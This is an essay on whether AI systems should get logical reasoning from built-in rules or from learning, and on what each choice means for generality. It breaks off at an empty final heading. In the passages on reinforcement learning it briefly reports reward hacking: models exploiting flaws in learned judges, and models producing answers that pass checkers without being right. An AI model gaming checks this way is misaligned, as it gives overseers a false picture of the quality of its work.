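# Built-in or learned: where AI systems should get their logical reasoning, and what each answer means for generality

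## The question since Turing, and the ideas needed to judge it

Designers can build rules of inference into an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the system can learn to reason logically through training. Both approaches appear in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind* and better known for proposing the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test.

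Near the end of the paper, Turing considered how to build a machine that could play the game. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if nothing went into the wastepaper basket. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. The child machine would resemble a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Turing accepted that opinions might vary on how little mechanism it should have. One could make the machine as simple as possible, or build in "a complete system of logical inference". With the second choice, he added in a footnote, "the logical system will not have to be learnt".

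Researchers have argued over that choice ever since. Built-in logic consists of the inference rules, logical facts and reasoning or checking programs that people write into a system before it processes any data. Learned reasoning is an ability to draw conclusions that a system acquires by adjusting to data or rewards. Turing did not say which he preferred. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, finds three strategies in Turing's paper (programming everything, learning from a blank start, and learning with logic and background knowledge supplied) and argues that Turing recommended the third. That reading is stronger than the text requires, and the third strategy is Muggleton's own research field. But he is right that Turing saw problems with both extremes, and people who hold the opposite view, best known from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard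 Sutton, have to address the same problems.

### Deduction, and why it is hard to do well

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the starting statements, the premises, are true. Turing's own example has a teacher giving an order to the child machine:

1. Teacher says "Do your homework now".
2. Everything that teacher says is true.
3. Therefore "Do your homework now" is an established fact.

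Turing's machine would be built to act on an order once the order is established, so it would start the homework. The third line follows by an inference rule, a pattern that permits a conclusion from premises of a given form. In the simplest such rule, "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". The main attraction of building logic in is that the rule works whatever A and B are about, so a programmer can write it once and apply it to homework, geometry or tax law.

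A reasoning procedure is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. It is complete if it can reach every conclusion that follows from the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness above completeness, because an incomplete program only fails to prove some true things, while an unsound one can derive false statements from true information. Soundness is also easier to secure by hand, because if each rule preserves truth, so does any chain of rules.

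Soundness does not help a program find a proof, though. At each point in a deduction the rules permit many next steps, and most of them do not lead to the proof. If there are ten permitted steps at each point, a ten-step proof is one of 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sequences. A computer that tries a million sequences a second can try them all in under three hours, but for a twenty-step proof it would need about three million years. If a guide could cut the ten options at each point to the two most promising, without discarding the right one, the ten-step proof would be one of 1,024 sequences.

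Search control is the choice of which permitted step to take next. Turing wrote that these choices separate "a brilliant and a footling reasoner" (footling means feeble or trivial) but do not affect whether the reasoner is sound or fallacious. Lecture notes for Temple University's *3203. Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* likewise state that the control strategy affects a system's efficiency and may affect its completeness, but never its soundness.

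A small problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through twice shows the difference. The premises are that everything is P or Q, that every P is R, and that every Q is R. The program must show that something is R. It assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction, using a single rule called resolution, which lets it conclude "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r". A program that combines every pair of lines it can reaches the contradiction on line 21, after deriving the same formula six times. A program that always continues from the line it has just derived reaches it on line 8. Four lines in each version only state the problem, so the first program makes seventeen inferences and the second makes four. Neither makes a logical mistake. On research problems, where derivations run to thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, this kind of saving decides whether the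 program finds a proof at all.

The early history supports this. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which used the built-in rules of a logical system to search for proofs. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, was meant to solve problems of every kind. It solved simple ones, but Muggleton writes that harder tasks involved too many combinations for it to handle.

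Turing thought that some advice about which step to take could come from an authority, and that the machine might produce other advice itself by generalising from experience. People can therefore write the rules of inference and leave search control to learning. Such a system stays sound even when the learned advice is bad, because a bad choice among permitted steps can only waste time or miss a proof.

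### How a machine learns to reason

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture of a handwritten digit. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by its parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The last layer produces the output, which in this example is a score for each digit from 0 to 9. The parameters start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless.

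Training improves them by small corrections. A program compares the output with the right answer, expresses the error as one number, the loss, and works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Then it moves each parameter a little in the helpful direction:

$$\text{new value} = \text{old value} - \text{step size} \times \text{slope of the loss}$$

After many examples the errors become rare. Nobody has told the network what makes a seven a seven, and whatever rule it follows is spread over its parameters, where people cannot simply read it off. Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. He also wrote that learned processes never give complete certainty of result. A network that has learned to draw correct conclusions in a million cases may still draw a false one in the next,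 because no step in its training ruled this out.

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training on a large body of writing raises the probability of the pieces that came next. To write, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. Further training usually teaches it to follow instructions. Much of the training text contains arguments, proofs and worked solutions, so the model is trained to continue those too, although no one has built an inference rule into it.

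Models do better on many problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This helps partly because each written step becomes input for the next calculation, much as a person uses scratch paper. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces how researchers built on the idea. Asking for intermediate steps improved results in arithmetic, common sense and symbolic puzzles, and sampling several chains and taking the most common final answer improved them further. Another method, STaR, had a model write many rationales and then trained it further on the successful ones. Nothing in the model forces each line of a chain of thought to follow from the line before, even though the chain looks like a deduction.

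Training on successes leads to reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Turing described this for his child machine and said he had tried it, but with a teaching method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. He also saw that if rewards and punishments are the only channel, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. He gave the example of a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. Turing therefore wanted a second channel for instructions, such as a symbolic language. The text that language models train on gives them something similar, and by the time reinforcement learning begins, they can already solve some of the problems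 some of the time. They need these early successes because if every attempt failed, each would earn the same zero reward and there would be nothing to reinforce.

For problems in mathematics and programming, a short program written by people can assign the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way, giving equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. The researchers avoided using a second neural network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit the flaws of such judges, a failure known as reward hacking. A language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought is called a reasoning model. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report found that developers increasingly seek gains from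 training after the initial stage, which is when this method is used.

The checking programs can be very simple. One described in *Learning to Correct* (2026) takes a string of moves (up, down, left, right), replays them on a maze, and gives 1 if the path reaches the goal without crossing a wall or leaving the grid, and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where such checks exist: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. It identifies only one way for the method to fail, which is that a model finds answers that pass the check without being right. The problem is wider for logic, because a checker that reads only the final number gives full marks to a chain of thought in which two errors cancel out. The reward therefore favours reasoning that tends to reach the right answer, whether or not it is valid. A proof checker such as Lean avoids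 this by verifying every step of a proof, but someone or something must first write the proof in its formal language. Many tasks have neither kind of check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) acknowledges that programs mostly cannot verify open-ended helpfulness, and developers fall back on learned judges there.

### Where people can put the logic

"Built in" can therefore mean several things, and where something is built in matters as much as how much is built in. The most obvious place is a store of facts. Turing imagined his machine's store largely filled with definitions and propositions, each with a status such as well-established fact, conjecture or statement by an authority. Another place is the inference rules applied to those facts. EQP, a theorem prover written by William McCune, had both. In the 1990s, given three equations that define a Robbins algebra, it proved that every Robbins algebra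 is also a Boolean algebra, a question Robbins and Alfred Tarski had been unable to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits much of this success to inference mechanisms written specially for operations like addition, where order and grouping make no difference. These made EQP faster on equations of that kind but would have helped little with other problems.

A solver is a finished program that combines rules with search control. It takes a problem in a formal language and returns an answer, and a language model can call it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a system named Logic-LM, in which the language model translates a question from English into logical notation and a solver does the inference. If the solver cannot read the translation, the model receives the error message and tries again. The solver's inference is sound, which no chain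 of thought can guarantee. But this guarantee does not cover the translation, so if the model misreads the question, the solver can reach a wrong answer through valid inference. A proof checker does less than a solver. It verifies a finished proof but need not be able to find one, so a person or another program has to devise the proof.

Logic can also go inside the network or into its training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) compares two such designs. The first puts a layer of logical rules on top of a network. The network assigns probabilities to possible readings of its input, and the layer calculates an answer's probability by adding up those of all the readings that fit it under the rules. An answer that would break the rules gets a probability of exactly zero. Designers can go further and use rules as templates for the structure of the network itself, an approach surveyed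 in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026). The second design turns the same kind of rules into a penalty that raises the loss whenever the network's output violates them. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) calls this enforcing consistency softly. The penalty applies only during training, so the trained network can still break a rule it has mostly learned to follow. Likewise, a reward from an answer checker shapes the model during training, but the checker can't stop a wrong answer later unless the developers keep it running.

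The term neuro-symbolic covers all of these mixtures of a trained network with explicit symbols and rules. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports one scheme that sorts them into six categories, and several rival schemes that don't agree with each other. In the six-part scheme, even AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading players at the board game Go, counts as a mixture, because its neural network guides a hand-written search. Knowing that a system is neuro-symbolic therefore tells us little about which of its conclusions we can rely on.

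### Skill and generality

A system may reason very well within its domain, the range of problems for which people designed or trained it, and be useless one step outside. Generality is how well it handles problems for which neither its designers nor its training prepared it. A high score on a test of one skill does not measure this. The AI researcher François Chollet tried to say what would in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper in which he also introduced the ARC puzzles. His definition, which ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzle competitions, still uses, makes intelligence a matter of how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The paper states it in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without the weights and the sums over different courses of training, the formula comes to this:

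$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the information about the task that the system contained before it began learning, including everything its designers wrote in. Experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of a good solution that cannot be worked out from the training cases. If the simplest program that handles all the training cases also handles the test cases, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for solving them.

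Suppose, using invented numbers, that three programs learn a new card game and play it equally well, so each has a skill of 1, and that the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The first program began with little relevant knowledge (0.1) and needed little practice (0.2), so its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second practised as little as the first (0.2), but its designers wrote most of the strategy in by hand (0.8), so its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. The third began with as little knowledge as the first (0.1) but played an enormous number of games (0.9), so its result is also 0.6. A leaderboard that measured only skill at the card game would show all three tied.

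ARC Prize says that unlimited priors or unlimited training data let developers "buy" skill. The expert systems of the 1970s and early 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN, used priors in the form of rules that people had entered, and they reasoned at the level of human specialists. Muggleton recalls that the cost of keeping experts at work on the rules later held the approach back. Each new field needed its own experts and rules. Training data can have a similar effect. If a network has seen enough solved examples of one kind of problem, almost any new problem of that kind will resemble one of them. The network can then score well without having learned anything that still works after a distribution shift, a difference between the problems it trained on and those it now faces.

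Chollet's measure allows built-in knowledge but counts against knowledge specific to the task on which the system is then tested. The formula penalizes priors according to how much information they contribute. A short general rule such as "from A and if-A-then-B, conclude B" contributes very little to any one task but is useful in many. A table of chess openings contributes far more and helps only with chess.

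*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the definition captures all of intelligence but grants that efficient learning of new skills is at least one manifestation of it. That narrower claim is enough for judging generality. A more practical problem is that nobody can compute the formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Testers have to approximate it by controlling what goes into the denominator. To do that, they need to know what the designers built in and what the training data contained, and the training data is very hard to establish for a language model trained on a large share of the public web. Testers usually address this by writing new problems and keeping them secret until the test.

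## The arguments for building logic in and for learning it

### A program that people can tell things

John McCarthy made the first detailed case for building logic in. "Programs with Common Sense" (1959) proposed the advice taker, a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and apply built-in inference rules to them. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it. People could then change the program's behavior by telling it something new, without rewriting it.

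In his worked example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The premises are that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. The program deduces that the man can walk to his car and then drive to the airport, so it advises him to walk to the car. If someone adds that the county has a railway station, the program can immediately plan a drive there, because its rule about driving covers any two places in the county. With a thousand short sentences giving the locations of a thousand places, the program can plan a drive between any of the 499,500 pairs.

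When McCarthy presented the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked it. In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel asked whether calling a taxi might be cheaper and whether the man could cancel his flight. He also pointed out that the example ignored time. His main objection was that McCarthy had not explained how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few relevant to a given deduction. McCarthy answered that he had meant the example as an aid to thought, not as a practical problem, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at that level. He said the logic was supposed to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises.

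Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, made the opposite complaint in the same discussion. McCarthy had assumed deductive logic, but Selfridge thought it was "something to be concocted", which a machine would have to arrive at like anything else. Bar-Hillel had also complained that the paper rested on unclear philosophical assumptions. McCarthy replied that anyone who programs a computer to learn from experience builds in a sort of theory of knowledge. If so, even a machine that worked out its own logic would start from assumptions people had put there.

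The advice taker's main attraction is less distinctive than it was in 1959, because people can now put a new fact into a language model's prompt and the model will often use its consequences in the same reply. But nothing in the model guarantees that it will draw a particular consequence, and the other arguments for built-in logic are about that guarantee.

### Errors in long chains

Suppose that a reasoner gets each step right with probability *p*, that its errors are independent, and that it never goes back to correct one. The probability that a chain of *n* steps contains no error is then

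$$p^n, \quad \text{and} \quad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A reasoner that is 99% reliable at each step produces a correct hundred-step chain only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% reliability per step, the figure rises to about 90% for a hundred steps but falls back to about 37% for a thousand. With sound rules, each step is 100% reliable, so the length of the chain makes no difference.

But the calculation depends on its assumptions. If the reasoner makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the hundred-step chain is correct 97% of the time. Three attempts by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that has misunderstood something tends to repeat the mistake. A sound checker is a better remedy. If it rejects every bad step and the reasoner tries again, a hundred correct steps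 take about 101 attempts on average. The argument therefore supports building in a checker much more than building in the whole reasoner, and it applies only where someone can state the steps formally enough to check.

The same arithmetic applies to premises. If a conclusion rests on a hundred independent premises, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is again 37%, however sound the rules are. Mathematicians can mostly ignore this because they choose their axioms, but a program reasoning about airports and taxis has to work from premises that may be false.

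### Whoever can think one thought can think another

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn were concerned more with gaps in what a mind can think than with reliability. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind is at bottom a neural network. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and they called this property systematicity. Native speakers don't have the gaps that a traveller who had memorised a phrase book could well have, since any line of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, put together in the same way, so that a mind equipped for one is automatically equipped for the other.

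They then extended the point to inference. People who can conclude P from "P and Q and R" can also conclude P from "P and Q". If a mind represents both premises as lists joined by "and", a single operation, detaching one item, handles both. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, each premise has its own node, and one node can be connected to the conclusion without the other. Such a network could simplify premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or follow any other arbitrary pattern.

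Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, had suggested getting round the problem by giving the network features that combine a thing with its role, such as "John as the one who loves". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied by comparing the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally with the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. If the features are John-as-agent, Bill-as-agent, loves, hates, Mary-as-patient and Sally-as-patient, both beliefs produce the same list. To tell them apart, the network has to record which features belong together, which amounts to giving it a grammar.

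None of this shows that a network can't reason systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that engineers could use a network to implement a symbol system, just as they use transistors. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes the challenge as a dilemma in which connectionists either fail to explain systematicity, or explain it by implementing a language of thought and so offer no alternative to one. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already answered that connectionists had never renounced structured representations and had tried many times to put them into networks. By 1994 there were quite a few such models, but according to the abstract of *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

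The dilemma matters less to machine designers than to psychologists. If a network learned to handle symbols properly through training, that would be a success for learning, however philosophers classified it. Symbolic programs don't guarantee systematicity either, unless the programmer puts "John" and "the girl" in the same grammatical class. Fodor and Pylyshyn's more useful demand was for a mechanism. They wrote that it was not enough to say that all the networks in people's heads happen to be systematic without explaining what makes them so. Researchers can test whether ordinary training can be that mechanism.

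Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks in 2018 on SCAN, a set of about 20,000 artificial commands. The network reads a command such as "jump twice" and writes out the actions, here JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. When they trained the networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the networks got more than 99% right. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations of the other verbs. The best network then scored about 1% on new commands containing "jump", almost exactly the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted. When Lake and Baroni held back commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21%.

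In 2023 they published a training method in *Nature*, called meta-learning for compositionality, that overcame much of the failure. Each training exercise came with a few worked examples and some new instructions, and the meanings of the words changed from one exercise to the next. Memorising what "jump" meant therefore didn't help, and the network could do well only by working out each word's meaning from the examples and combining it with the others. The network was an ordinary transformer, the design behind today's language models, with no symbolic module. On a task with invented words, 25 people got about 80% of the answers right, and the network did about as well and made some of the same kinds of mistake. On SCAN's "jump" test its error rate was below 1%.

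The method still failed when the correct output was longer than those in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a person might handle a short argument but not a longer one of the same form. They attributed this to limited memory, which is why pencil and paper help. A chain of thought may help a language model in the same way. It is more awkward for the learning side that, although the model acquired the mechanism through training, Lake and Baroni wrote the program that generated the exercises and designed it so that only systematic solutions would work.

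### What has to be there before any rule

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows a limit on what anyone can achieve by writing rules down. Achilles tries to make the Tortoise accept a step from Euclid. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A). The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing (B). Therefore the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, so Achilles asks him to grant a further statement: if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs another statement, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on. Months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

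Programmers face the same problem. They can store the sentence "from A and if-A-then-B, conclude B" in a database, but by itself it is just another entry. Some part of the system has to draw the conclusion from the premises. In a theorem prover the inference engine does this, so no number of added logical facts can replace it.

Carroll's regress shows that a reasoner needs a disposition to infer that is not itself another premise, but it doesn't show that people have to write that disposition themselves. In a theorem prover it is a set of instructions, and in a trained network it would be a pattern in the parameters. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something" and not merely being taught how propositions are related. If anything, that view fits the case for learned logic better.

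Learning does have to start from something. This is the central point of *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a 2022 essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of relying on neural networks alone. He argued that either symbol manipulation is innate or something else is innate that lets a system acquire it. That is hard to deny, because a network has a structure and a training procedure before it sees any data. The dispute is over how much more it needs. Marcus argues for building in more because it could make learning more efficient. LeCun's convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detector to every part of an image, learn faster because people built that constraint in, and Marcus thinks some built-in symbol manipulation could bring greater gains.

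Both sides also cite evidence about how people reason. In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up sentences with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", followed by sentences made of new syllables. Most of the infants paid more attention when the new sentences broke the pattern, so they had apparently learned the pattern and not just the sounds. Marcus takes such results as a sign that the capacity exists before schooling, although he concedes that they don't prove it innate. Noticing a repeated syllable also falls well short of deduction. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning set out the contrary view in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They describe an empiricist tradition in which symbols are cultural inventions for coordinating with others, and reasoning in one's head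 derives from outward practices such as language and mathematics. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the psychologist Alexander Luria, who questioned unschooled farmers in Soviet Central Asia in the early 1930s. He told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and asked what colour the bears there were. Many declined to answer because they had never been there, whereas people with a little schooling answered readily. But the farmers reasoned well about things they knew, so school may have taught people to accept a stranger's premises for the sake of argument rather than how to infer.

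### When the premises have exceptions

The arguments for learning begin with the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every exception to an everyday premise. "If you turn the key, the car starts" is a sensible belief, but it is false if the battery is flat, the tank is empty or a thief has taken the engine. McCarthy put this problem first in his own notes on the *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986).

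Ordinary deductive logic works badly with such premises because adding a premise can never remove a conclusion. If a program believes the rule about the key and then learns that the battery is flat and the car won't start, it keeps its earlier prediction and so holds a contradiction. From the late 1970s, logicians developed non-monotonic logics, which allow a program to draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it when an exception turns up.

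*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) noted that researchers had mostly not checked whether nonmonotonic logics gave the expected results on practical problems. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale tested these logics with an example that became famous. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. By default, facts stay as they are unless something changes them. People conclude that the gun stays loaded during the wait and that Fred dies, which makes one exception to the default, because Fred stops being alive. But another story also has only one exception: the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred stays alive. A logic that simply prefers the fewest exceptions therefore does not favor the story in which Fred dies.

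McDermott had been a prominent advocate of logic in AI. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), he gave up on writing down common-sense knowledge as axioms because he thought very little interesting reasoning is deductive. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and concludes that a person drank the soda has made a good guess about the cause, not a deduction. Doyle largely agreed in a published commentary, *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987). In *Logic in AI* (1986), McCarthy called McDermott's paper a recantation and told fellow users of logic to pay it careful attention.

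*Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) gives his detailed answer. He reported that his group already had two new formalisms that got Fred's death right. He insisted that deduction was still an essential part of reasoning about the cup, even if something else was involved. He called logic "the only game in town" and predicted that anyone who devised another way to express general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. But he conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of how they would use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism. Even the axioms for the blocks world, a toy world of blocks on a table, assumed a very special situation.

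That concession explains why hand-written logic so often stays within the domain for which people wrote it. The inference rules are general, but people have to supply everything the rules work on again for each new subject, including the vocabulary, the facts and the decisions about which exceptions matter. A more flexible logic removes only part of the difficulty. Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, points out that logicians have long had systems with degrees of truth, in which "Ann is tall" might have the value 0.6. If "Bob is tall" has the value 0.4, then "Ann and Bob are tall" gets the lower of the two, 0.4. This handles vague words well, but someone or something still has to supply the 0.6, and it does not deal with flat batteries. Belle proposes letting a neural network provide such numbers.

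The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling takes a similarly practical view in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. Symbolic knowledge helps a system apply what it knows to new situations, she says, but reduces accuracy where rules have many exceptions. Her former student Jiayuan Mao gives an example of the benefit. A purely neural system needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. When Mao used a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them, 10% of that number was enough to reach the same accuracy, and 1% gave 92%. The questions concerned a few solid shapes with fixed properties, so there were few exceptions to deal with.

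### Search, learning and the games people used to test them

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) uses the history of AI to argue for learning. He claims that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, that this helped at first and then held progress back, and that the breakthroughs came from general methods that could use more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributes this pattern to the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys about 32 times as much computation after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A method that keeps improving with more computation will eventually overtake one that depends on what its designers knew at the start.

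Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can grow without limit. People write search programs, including theorem provers, which can also explore more possibilities on a faster computer. The things Sutton says not to build in are ideas about the contents of the world, such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. His examples therefore count heavily against writing out a large body of knowledge about a subject, but much less against building in a handful of inference rules that apply to every subject. Sutton himself draws a stricter line. Scientific American reports that he said in 2025 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

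The Go programs from Google DeepMind offer a good test, because over four years the company removed one human contribution after another. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It began with the rules of Go and random moves, and after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. Later that year, AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero (2019) looked ahead without access to the rules, by learning to predict the consequences of its moves. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and also learned to play 57 Atari video games.

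| System | Human games in training | Rules used when looking ahead | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Written by people | Written by people |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Written by people | Written by people |
| AlphaZero | No | Written by people | Written by people |
| MuZero | No | Learned | Written by people |

The search at the heart of these programs works as follows. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. A neural network then estimates who is winning there and which moves look promising, and the program updates its averages for every move along the line. From AlphaGo Zero on, the program chooses which move to follow next by taking the one with the highest value of roughly

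$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability that the network gives it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has made 100 tries. One move has an average result of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 79 tries, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.575. Another has an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and 21 tries, so it scores 0.45 + 0.3 × 10 ÷ 22, or about 0.586, and the program looks at it next. The network learns *P* and the estimates behind *Q*, but people wrote the formula that combines them.

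In a 2018 paper on AlphaZero, Marcus argued that the programs had not learned tree search from data, so they were poor evidence that a system could start as a blank slate. He was right about the search, and MuZero's search was built in too. MuZero also kept a small part of the rules. Its search could consider illegal moves deeper in the tree, but the game software supplied the legal moves at the actual position, so it could not play an illegal one. Still, the history supports Sutton on the question he cared about most. Each time the designers removed knowledge about a game, the program played as well as before or better. The parts they kept were short and general, and would have worked for many other games.

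AlphaZero's training method was more general than the networks it produced. DeepMind had to train a separate network for each board game, so the one trained on chess couldn't play shogi. Each network also needed an enormous number of practice games, which counts against AlphaZero if we measure systems as Chollet proposed, by how efficiently they acquire new skills.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that successful learning systems still relied on human design, but in other places. Engineers design convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, people label the training images, and most problems need a specially designed network. Brooks cited a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and speed limit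 signs are white. If engineers correct the network by collecting and labelling many more pictures, he argued, they are building in the same knowledge more slowly.

Lake and Baroni's exercises fit this description well, and so does a reward program that checks answers. But Brooks treats all human contributions alike, and they differ in how widely they apply. A hand-written rule about the colour of stop signs helps only with road signs, while the transformer, which is also a human design, now works for text, images, computer code and proofs. Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper, since progress on individual chips was slowing. Companies have still greatly increased their training computation since 2019, partly by buying far more chips, though this supports his complaint that only very rich organisations can afford the method.

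### If a network learns to use symbols

By 2022 the argument had narrowed to a question that Browning and LeCun asked: do people have to hard-code symbol manipulation, or can a system learn it? They held that networks could learn it from examples of people using symbols, and that language models were already doing so, though not reliably. The image generator DALL-E could draw a bearded philosopher in a tropical shirt, but when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes made the beagle pink or put the harness on the squirrel. Critics such as Marcus saw these mistakes as a fundamental limit, but Browning and LeCun thought networks could overcome them, and listed several supposed limits that networks had got past since the 1960s. They added that a hand-written symbol module would be an unnecessary bottleneck for all reasoning and could block solutions that no programmer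 had thought of.

Marcus replied that nobody had ever denied that symbol manipulation might be learnable. He distinguished how a system acquires an ability from how the finished system works. He argued that a network that learns to manipulate symbols still contains both a network and symbols, so "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". This is a fair point about what to call the result. But whether people should write the logic or let a system learn it is a question about acquisition, and a learned hybrid would support Browning and LeCun's answer.

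Marcus divided systems into those that have symbol manipulation built in, those that lack it but can acquire it, and those that cannot acquire it even with adequate training. He put the networks of 2022 in the last group. His evidence included Minerva, a Google language model trained for mathematics that still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Reasoning models now do such multiplications routinely, so that example is out of date. It was still reasonable of Marcus to ask for a reason, beyond past success, to expect the next problem to be solved. The same objection applies to Sutton's history.

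Vaishak Belle and Marcus have since restated the case for a separate reasoning component in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). They start from the fact that a valid argument stays valid when someone swaps one name for another throughout. They reason that if language models do well on problems like those in their training but make mistakes on slight variations, a solver distinct from the language model is "unavoidable". The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The studies they cite tested models from 2025 or earlier, and later models are far better at mathematics and programming. Mistakes by particular models can show that a solver would be useful at the time, but not that every future model will need one.

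Belle and Marcus are more persuasive about guarantees. A network outputs probabilities, so it may give some probability to an answer that breaks a rule. Where such an answer would be dangerous, designers have good reason to add a component that rules it out. Belle and Marcus also concede that neuro-symbolic methods are probably necessary but not sufficient. They note that language models with mathematical tools have had trouble turning word problems into the right calculations and using the tools correctly.

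### What each side predicts about generality

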